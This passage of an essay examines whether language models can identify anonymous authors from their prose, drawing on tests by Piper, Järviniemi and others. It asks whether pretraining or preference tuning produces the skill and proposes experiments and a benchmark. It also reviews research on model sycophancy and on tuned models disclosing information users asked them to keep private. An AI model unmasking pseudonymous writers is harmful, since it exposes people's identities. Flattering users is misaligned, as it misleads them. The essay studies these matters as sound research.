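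Piper ruled out some simple explanations. She used a private mode with no memory, had a friend repeat the test on his computer, and tried it through the developer interface. The texts were unpublished, so Claude couldn't have memorised them. She accepts that the political column considerably reduced the number of likely authors, and that the college essay described policy debating, which she has also written about in public. The film review and the novel are harder to explain by topic, since she hadn't published in either genre.

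Claude couldn't identify friends of Piper's who had published little under their own names. But when given one friend's messages from a private chat channel, it guessed two other members of the channel, including Piper. She thinks friends pick up one another's writing habits. A reader of her article suggested instead that Claude had learned that Piper plays this guessing game, and so tries her name first. The prompt she published for the film review does call the passage part of "a series of tests". One could test the two explanations by submitting passages by 50 similar columnists with the same prompt and counting how often Claude wrongly guesses Piper.

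In *A case study on truesight capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7*, Olli Järviniemi repeated his prompts, which makes his results easier to judge. In one test, he told the model that he was studying how well it could identify him, then gave it two short messages translated from Finnish. The model named him in 12 of 30 answers, called him Oliver Järviniemi in one, and named Kaj Sotala, another Finnish writer on the same forum, in the other 17. One of the messages mentioned a list of about 20 Finns whose writing he had asked Claude to tell apart. The model could therefore infer from the prompt that the author was probably a Finn who experiments with language models, and few people with much public writing fit that description.

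Järviniemi found better evidence of style in a 500-word English text about AI evaluations. Claude consistently recognised him as the author, so he cut the text from the end until Claude no longer did. Removing one sentence, which ended "because I am anxious other people would dismiss it as such", lowered the score from 6 out of 12 to 0 out of 12. The sentence contains no name or technical term, and Järviniemi takes the drop as a sign that Claude was using style. If the sentence had made no difference, a gap that large would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. But he picked out this cut because of the drop, so the real probability of a chance result is higher. The sentence also expresses a personal worry, so Claude may have been using its content as well as its style.

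Järviniemi also tested whom Claude names when a text gives almost no clues about its author. He gave it one sentence, about a topic that had come up in a discussion with the writer's mother, and insisted on an answer. When Claude gave a specific name, the most common one seemed to be Scott Alexander. A correct guess of "Scott Alexander" would therefore be weak evidence that Claude had recognised his style.

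Other people's attempts had mixed results. Rauno Arike, an Estonian researcher whom Claude had often named in Järviniemi's tests, tried three pairs of his own messages, ten times each. Claude named him seven times for one pair and once for each of the others. The main difference was that the pair that worked mentioned MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. When he changed Estonia to Finland in that pair, the guesses split evenly between him and Järviniemi. A few facts seem to have mattered more than prose style in his case.

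Another forum user reported four successes and four failures, and thought the successes came from topics the model associated with that user. One of Piper's readers couldn't reproduce her result at first, and noticed that most of Claude's wrong guesses were writers listed in the reader's saved preferences. After the reader deleted the list, Claude kept answering "Kelsey Piper". Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that its writer Tom Chivers replicated the finding with a passage from his 2019 book. Claude might have remembered the passage, since the book was already published.

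A low score can also mislead, because a model may decline to guess. Desai and colleagues tested Fable 5.2 on 500 Reddit comments in two ways. When asked a short question in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the model named someone for only 34 comments and was right for 22. When given a detailed prompt through the developer interface, it named someone for 480 and was right for 181. Someone who tried only the short question would have concluded that the model could identify about 4% of these authors, when it could identify at least 36%.

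### Why the model's explanation is weak evidence

Models usually give reasons for their guesses. These can sound convincing, but Piper found that they were often nonsense. Claude's explanation for its guess about her film review was that effective altruists famously love the film. Piper is associated with that movement but doubts the claim. ChatGPT's explanation for its guess about her college essay was that the writer would clearly go on to explain complex policy ideas. She suspects that the models make up these explanations after guessing.

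If the model names an author before explaining its guess, the explanation can't have influenced the guess and may just be a list of reasons that make the name plausible. If the reasoning comes first, as Järviniemi's prompt required, it can affect the answer but may still leave out what mattered most. For example, "The author seems to be Finnish" might be a real step towards the name, even if an odd rhythm in the sentences influenced the guess more and was never mentioned.

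Desai and colleagues used Gemini 4 Argon with web search to check 5,414 claims from models' explanations of the ICML reviews, and the check found support for 96% of them. But a true statement about a reviewer's research interests may have played no part in the guess, so the check doesn't show how the models made their guesses.

Changing the text is more informative. In a separate task of deciding whether a person or an AI had written something, Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text was human because it contained a date from before language models existed. The researchers changed every year to 2026 in 190 documents that contained dates. They asked who wrote the prose and who had the ideas, and on each question at most four of the model's 190 verdicts changed, no more than when they asked the same question again. The date had therefore hardly ever determined the verdict, even when the model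 gave it as a reason. Järviniemi's cuts to texts apply the same method to naming authors.

### A proposed benchmark

The forum post *Truesight* argues that anecdotes show truesight is possible but don't measure it, and proposes a benchmark called TruesightBench. The post's author hadn't started work on it, didn't expect to for at least a year, and invited others to help build it.

The benchmark would separately measure how well models infer an author's traits and how well they pick the author from a list of known candidates, varying the length of the text and the number of candidates. It would not ask models to name an author without a list, so it would not directly test what Piper and Järviniemi reported. To account for memorised writing, it would compare results for authors whose work is public with results for recruits who write new texts for the test. In case a model is reluctant to answer,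 it would have to choose from fixed options, or researchers would read off the probability it gives each one.

Each text would also come in altered versions, with names of people, places and organisations hidden, punctuation and capitals standardised, sentences shuffled, or the whole text paraphrased. The post suggests that the simple explanations don't account for a skill that survives all these changes. That is right for hidden names, but paraphrasing removes the style itself, so a model that still identifies the author of a thoroughly paraphrased text is probably relying on content. If a model recognises style, its accuracy should stay high when names are hidden and fall when the text is paraphrased.

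The plan also includes human guessers and a traditional *stylometric* classifier, which identifies authors from features such as sentence length, punctuation and the frequency of common words like "of" and "the". Desai and colleagues did not report such a comparison for human authors. Without one, it is hard to say whether a model that picks the right author from a list is unusually sensitive to style or is picking up the same habits that a simple word count would reveal.

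## Which training stage produces the skill

The models that recognised Kelsey Piper's and Olli Järviniemi's writing had been through both pretraining and tuning, as had the five that Desai and colleagues asked to name authors. Their success could therefore come from either stage. To separate the two, we can work out what each stage rewards and compare models before and after tuning.

### What predicting text rewards

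Pretraining measures error in the same way as training on examples, as −ln(p) for the probability p that the model gave to the right next token. Knowing who is writing reduces this error, because the right prediction is an average over possible authors:

> P(next word | text) = sum over authors of P(author | text) × P(next word | author, text)

This has the same form as the earlier formula for raters' choices, with authors replacing types of reader. A good guess about the author helps in pretraining wherever authors write differently, but with ratings, guessing the reader well helps only if the raters' choices reflect that reader's taste.

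Suppose half the writers in a collection are British and call a home on one floor a "flat" 90% of the time, while the other half are American and do so 10% of the time. A model that can't tell them apart gives "flat" a probability of 50%, for an average error of 0.69. The error falls to 0.47 if the model identifies the writer's nationality correctly nine times in ten, and to 0.33 if it always does. Recognising the writer also reduces error in predicting spelling, punctuation, opinions and favourite phrases, over trillions of tokens.

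Pretraining even gives a model practice at identifying authors. When an email ends with a signature, or a web page prints the username below a comment, the model predicts the author's name from the text. Its error is 6.9 if it gives the right name a probability of 0.1%, and 0.69 if that probability is 50%. When the byline comes first, the model learns how a person with that name writes. Human feedback offers little comparable practice, because choosing the better of two answers about vaccines, for example, provides no information about how Kelsey Piper writes.

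Evidence from finished models fits this account. Desai and colleagues asked models to rate their familiarity with each author's name from 0 to 3. Opus 5.5 named the writer for 92% of stories by authors it rated as well known, but for fewer than 2% of texts by authors it rated as unknown. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 76% of the ICML reviews by people it gave the top rating and for none by people it gave the lowest. The researchers also counted how often each reviewer's name appeared near the name of a machine learning conference in Dolma, an open collection of pretraining text. This count correlated at 0.31 with the share of a reviewer's reviews that Fable 5.2 recognised, compared with 0.13 for the reviewer's number of published papers and 0.11 for citations. A correlation of 0.31 is modest, but Dolma is only a stand-in for Anthropic's training data, which outsiders can't inspect.

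Opus 5.5 can also go from an author's name to their style. Desai and colleagues gave it only a Reddit username and the name of a forum, had it write two comments in that user's style, then asked it who had written them. It identified the user from at least one of its imitations for 74 of the 166 familiar accounts it had recognised from real comments, and for 9 of the 219 familiar accounts it had failed to recognise. A text predictor should show this pattern, because it would use the same knowledge of a user's style to imitate them and to recognise them.

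These results make it very likely that knowledge of particular people comes from pretraining. They do not show whether tuning makes a model better at applying that knowledge, because Desai and colleagues did not test any base model on naming authors.

### Base models and famous names

People who experiment with base models report on internet forums that truesight is more prominent in them than in tuned models. One user gave the base version of GPT-4 a personal text, formatted as a blog post, and asked for continuations. One continuation was a second post listing the blogger's beliefs, including several unusual ones that the user held but thought the text hadn't revealed. The list also included beliefs the user didn't hold, and it missed the user's main interest at the time, AI. Stories like this show that a base model is capable of truesight, but they are poor evidence that base models are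 better at it, because people are more likely to write about a striking success than a failure.

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI whom models often recognise, thinks that models tuned with RLHF are still capable of "a lot of truesight", but that their guesses about who wrote a text narrow to a few famous names. When he tested ChatGPT-4 on his own writing, it listed well-known machine learning researchers such as Ilya Sutskever, Daphne Koller and Geoffrey Hinton, most of whom write nothing like him. In tests by Arun Jose that Gwern quotes, ChatGPT-4 suggested the AI critic Timnit Gebru for comments by two quite different people, one of them Gwern. Claude did much better in the same tests. It firmly attributed Gwern's comment to him, and Jose thought its guesses about the other comment might have been better than those of GPT-4's base version. Claude is also a tuned model, so tuning doesn't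 always narrow the guesses in this way, although Claude's pretraining was different too.

The formula for the best policy shows that a tuned model can name the true author of a text less often without losing any skill at recognising authors. Suppose a base model gives the true author a probability of 30% and a famous researcher 10%, with the rest spread over other people. If raters favour names they recognise, so that the famous name scores 0.5 more than the others, then at β = 0.25 the tuned model names the famous researcher 45% of the time and the true author 18% of the time. The odds between the true author and any equally obscure candidate stay the same, so a test in which the model chose between those two would show no loss of skill, even though a test in which it had to supply a name would show a large one.

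Giving a model a list of candidates doesn't remove the problem by itself. In *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (2026), three tuned open models had to pick from ten authors, and each concentrated its guesses on some of them. The three models favoured different authors, which suggests that the bias comes more from the model than from the texts. The experiment included no base models, so it doesn't show that tuning causes the bias.

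Tuning can also narrow the range of styles a model writes in. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) compared generated texts with human ones on six dimensions of style, and in English the base version of Llama 3.1 came closest to the human texts overall. The tuned version of GPT-3.5 failed completely on some texts, writing them all in much the same style. This narrowing is further reason to expect that tuning changes how a model uses its knowledge of authors, though a model that writes in fewer styles may still recognise many.

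### What preference training could add

Even if a model learns during pretraining to infer who is writing, human feedback could still matter a great deal. A base model uses its guess about the writer to predict what they will say next, while an assistant needs to use that guess to choose an answer that suits them. RLHF can train this second use by rewarding plain words when the model's activations indicate a child, without making the model any better at recognising children.

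Once a model's answer depends on its guess about the reader, more accurate guesses earn more reward, so training favors them. In the example with novices and experts, each ten-point increase in the cue's accuracy raised the win rate by six points. Pretraining spreads a model's capacity over everything that helps predict text, much of it unrelated to authors, while preference training could concentrate on the few distinctions that matter to users, such as how much they know about a subject. This is the best argument that human feedback creates skill rather than just redirecting it, but it applies mainly to traits that predict which answer people like, and few users' preferences depend on whether the model can tell one newspaper columnist from another.

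Tuning could also make the skill easier to elicit, since a base model may not treat "Who wrote this?" as a question to answer. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found a clear example with a different skill. He asked models whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. Probes could read the truth almost perfectly from the activations of every model, base or tuned, but several base models' answers didn't reflect it. Tuned versions answered much better. In OLMo 2 and Apertus, two open models whose developers published a copy from each stage of tuning, the improvement was already there after training on example answers, so it didn't require training on human preferences. This suggests that tuning can bring out knowledge that a base model has but doesn't use.

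### Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7

Järviniemi also ran his tests on Claude Opus 4.6, the version before the one he mainly studied.

| Text | Opus 4.6 named him | Opus 4.7 named him |
|---|---|---|
| Two short messages about his experiments | 3 of 6 times | 12 of 30 times |
| 500 words on building a bot for a card game | 0 of 6 | consistently |
| 500 words on AI evaluations | 0 of 6 | consistently |
| 300 words in Finnish on Pythagoras's theorem | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

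Opus 4.7 did much better than the older version on the two English texts, but no better on the short messages, where Järviniemi describes its success rate as around 50%. If the versions were equally good, a gap as large as none of six against six of six would occur by chance only about 0.2% of the time. The gap for the Finnish text is less certain, since chance would produce one that large about 8% of the time. But repeating a question shows only how a model handles that particular text, and all the texts are by one man. Järviniemi also mentions that Opus 4.7 fails to recognise some of his other English writing. If he chose these texts because Opus 4.7 had recognised them, the comparison is biased in its favour.

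Even if the gain is real, preference training is one of several possible causes. The newer model may have learned from more recent text. Järviniemi put code for the card game online on 23 January 2026, and Anthropic says Opus 4.7's training data ends in January 2026. Opus 4.7 still named him six times out of six when he removed the paragraph that connected him with the game, so it didn't need that clue. But it could have learned from other recent writing by or about him. He credits most of the skill to pretraining, where the model learned that he is Finnish, took part in mathematics competitions and has written a paper on deception by language models.

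Scale may also explain the skill, because larger models tend to retain more about obscure people. Or the skill may improve with general capability. Desai and colleagues tested 72 models on whether a person or an AI had written a text and supplied its ideas. Among the 61 models with a score on an index of general capability, accuracy had a correlation of 0.94 with that score. This task is easier than naming a person, but the result suggests that it is hard to credit a gain between two versions of a model to any single change in training.

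Reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming could also help, by teaching a model to use reasoning to identify a writer. Desai and colleagues varied how much Fable 5.2 reasoned before it named the writers of Reddit comments. Accuracy barely changed for accounts it rated as very familiar, from 88% at the lowest setting to 89% at the highest, but rose from 8% to around 40% for accounts it rated as a little familiar. Järviniemi turned off Claude's built-in reasoning but prompted it to think before answering, so better reasoning could still have improved its guesses.

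Opus 4.7 may also just have been more willing to name someone. Järviniemi doesn't say what Opus 4.6 answered when it failed, so its failures could have been wrong names or refusals. Refusals made a large difference when Desai and colleagues tested Fable 5.2 on Reddit comments through two interfaces. Nobody outside Anthropic can separate these explanations without copies of both Claude models from each stage of training.

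### Sycophancy before human feedback

In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic compared base and tuned models more directly by testing them for sycophancy. They gave models a short biography of a user, who stated an opinion about language research or politics and then asked whether the model agreed with a related claim. Larger models sided with the user much more often. The amount of RLHF made little difference, and even models with none were strongly sycophantic. If that holds generally, human feedback can't be the main reason that models tell people what they want to hear.

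The forum post *openai api base models are not sycophantic at any size* ran the questions about language research on OpenAI's models and got very different results. Two base models, davinci and davinci-002, agreed with the user about 54% of the time, where 50% would mean the user's opinion had no effect. A commenter with access to the base version of GPT-4 reported 56.7%. Two tuned models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, were clearly sycophantic, and in an earlier run of the same test both agreed with the user more than 90% of the time. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train text-davinci-003 but not text-davinci-002, which learned by imitating example answers and outputs that human raters scored highly. Human approval could therefore have encouraged sycophancy in both models, and reinforcement learning may not have been necessary.

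Perez suggested that the results conflicted because the two analyses used different measures. The post averaged the probability of the agreeable answer, while his team counted how often that answer was the more likely one. The post's author tried the team's measure and got very similar results. Adding "I believe the best answer is", a phrase from Anthropic's prompts, also changed little. Another reader of the post wondered whether Anthropic's model without RLHF had already had some training to imitate a polite assistant, though the wording of the 2022 paper suggests that it was a true base model. The results might also conflict because base models agree or disagree depending on the kind of web page the prompt resembles, since people mostly agree on some sites and mostly argue on others.

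A forum commenter who had written that reinforcement learning causes sycophancy withdrew the claim after looking at the earlier experiments. He concluded that most base models are sycophantic to some degree, and that later training increases some kinds of sycophancy in some models but has little effect, or the opposite effect, on others. That is a fair reading of the evidence. A base model can therefore shift its answers towards the person asking before any rater is involved, and this already varies between companies at that stage. But the users in these tests stated their opinions, so the models didn't have to infer anything about them.

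### Following a model through its training

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, tested four open models of up to 7 billion parameters before tuning, after training on example answers, and after preference training on HH-RLHF. In their privacy test, a user told the model a piece of personal information, asked it to keep the information private, and then asked for it. The models revealed it more often after tuning, and most of the increase came from preference training. The test measures whether a model does what the latest message asks. It doesn't show that human feedback makes models better at exposing people, because the user had just given the model the information and it didn't have to infer anything.

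A growing tendency to say yes could explain several of their other results too. The models agreed with fewer than 40% of stereotyped statements before tuning and with over 80% after. They also got better at recognising immoral acts, but every act in that test was immoral and the models were asked whether it went against human morality, so saying yes more often would improve their scores. An author test with yes-or-no questions would have the same weakness. Most of the increase in agreement with stereotypes came from training on the example answers. Raters had preferred those answers in HH-RLHF, so even this stage passed on human judgements.

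Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Inside you are many wolves*, tracked how models balance honesty and kindness during preference training. In a typical scenario, someone asks a friend's opinion of a cake that the friend privately rates two stars out of five, and the model chooses between replies such as "not amazing" and "terrible". The researchers fitted a mathematical model of polite speech to these choices to estimate how much weight each language model gives to being informative, being kind and appearing to be both. They trained versions of Qwen and Llama, each on two sets of feedback with two methods, for eight combinations.

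The weights changed most in the first quarter of training. The choice of starting model seemed to matter more than the feedback data or the method, though HH-RLHF led to more weight on kindness than the other dataset did. This fits the view that feedback adjusts what a model already has. However, both starting models had already been instruction-tuned, so the differences between them could come from that stage as well as from pretraining. The test also didn't vary who was asking for an opinion, so it measures a general leaning towards kindness, not adaptation to a reader.

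Laubrock came closer to testing author inference by asking six base models and their tuned versions whether a person or an AI had written a text. The texts were German chat messages, newspaper articles and textbook summaries. The students who wrote the chat messages never published them, and the newspaper articles were apparently not available in digital form, so the models are unlikely to have memorised either. The human textbook summaries came from published books. Laubrock measured how well each model's preference between the answers "person" and "AI" separated the human texts from the AI texts. The results can be converted into the chance that a model rates a random AI text as more AI-like than a random human text, where 50% means no skill.

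Tuning made the models worse in 14 of 18 comparisons. The average loss was about enough to take a model from 60% to 50%, and Gemma 3 12B fell from 88% to 68% on the textbook summaries. The published copies from each stage show when the losses happened:

| Model and texts | Base model | After example answers | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B, textbook summaries | 62% | 49% | 49% |
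| OLMo 2 7B, textbook summaries | 47% | 36% | 37% |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct, chat messages | 49% | 47% | 42% |

In the first two rows, which are typical, most of the change came from the example answers. The third row is an exception. Preference training caused more of the change there, but it also made the model worse. Scores below 50% mean the model had the texts in the wrong order, mistaking features of human writing for signs of AI.

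The tuned models' activations still contained the information needed for a correct answer. Probes on them separated the texts well, although a simple classifier based on word frequencies did about as well. Showing the models 16 labelled examples usually helped, but the tuned model still did worse than its base version in all five direct comparisons. So not knowing which features went with which label doesn't fully explain why the tuned models did worse.

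These results are evidence against the idea that preference training generally improves a model's judgement of authors. They don't rule out improvement in other judgements, since knowing whether a machine wrote a text does little to help a model predict which answer its user would like. The models were also small. Fable 5.2, a much larger tuned model, correctly judged who had written the prose in 94% of the 860 documents that Desai and colleagues assembled, so tuning evidently doesn't have to ruin the skill.

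Laubrock also ran a controlled experiment, in which he trained copies of OLMo 2's base version on the same 20,000 conversations and gave some of them about 2,000 extra examples of judging whether a person or an AI had written a news article. Some copies saw correct labels, while others saw random labels, labels based on how formal the text was, or an unrelated question about the same articles. The copies that saw correct labels got better at judging the newspaper and textbook texts but put the chat messages in the wrong order. A small amount of training can therefore improve a model's judgement of authorship on some texts and worsen it on others. However, these examples taught the judgement directly, while human feedback is claimed to produce the skill as a by-product.

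### Predictions that separate the explanations

The explanations make different predictions about a model tested before and after preference training. In a *forced choice*, the model has to pick from a few given authors, so refusals or a bias toward famous names can't hide its ability to identify the right one.

| Test | Pretraining produced the skill | Feedback made it easier to use | Feedback sharpened it |
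|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice, before and after feedback | No change | No change | Better after |
| Open question, before and after | No change, given a suitable prompt | Better after | Better after |
| Forced choice, when askers rate their own answers instead of other people's | No difference | No difference | Better |
| Traits the model infers better after feedback | None | Any, if one asks openly | Mainly those that predict users' tastes |

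More than one explanation can be right. A model might learn to recognize Kelsey Piper's style in pretraining, start naming her after training on example answers, and get better at spotting novices through human feedback. The last row of the table allows for this by treating each trait separately. If human feedback improved the model's inferences, the model should get better at judging whether a writer understands vaccines, which affects the answer they want, but not at judging whether they come from Leeds or Bristol.

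### An experiment to test them

The most informative experiment would start from one open base model and train it once on example answers. Researchers would then recruit a large, varied group, including children and specialists if possible, and have each person write questions and choose between two answers to each. Later, each person would choose between the answers to somebody else's questions, based on their own taste rather than what the asker might want.

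This produces two sets of ratings of the same answers to the same questions, from the same people, so the raters' overall tastes are identical in both. The only planned difference is that in one set, where people rate answers to their own questions, the wording of a question can predict what its rater likes. The researchers would train one copy of the model on each set, using the same method and number of steps, and keep a third copy without preference training. If practice at reading users creates the skill, the copy trained on askers' own ratings should be better at inferring things about authors than the copy trained on strangers' ratings.

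People may choose more carefully when the question is their own, which would give one copy less noisy data. To check this, the researchers could have participants repeat some choices in both conditions. If the askers are more consistent, reversing a few of their choices at random would make the two sets equally noisy.

For the author test, the writers would be new recruits who have published nothing, so the model couldn't rely on anything it had learned about them in pretraining. Each would write several short texts on set topics. The model would read one text and then choose which of two others the same person wrote. The two options would share a topic, which would differ from that of the first text. As in Laubrock's study, the researchers would compare the probabilities the model gives to the two options, a method that also works for base models, and average over both orders to cancel any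 preference for the option that comes first. Separate questions would test how well the model infers traits such as expertise and home region.

If one copy were right 60% of the time and the other 65%, the researchers would need about 1,500 independent questions per copy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Questions about the same writer aren't fully independent, so they would need more than that. They would also need to repeat the training several times with different random settings, because two copies trained on identical data can differ by a few percentage points.

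Researchers should also give both copies new questions from new users and ask those users which answers they prefer. If users don't prefer the answers from the copy trained on askers' ratings, that training probably failed to teach the model to fit its readers. In that case, researchers couldn't use an equal score on the author test to judge whether such a skill carries over to naming authors.
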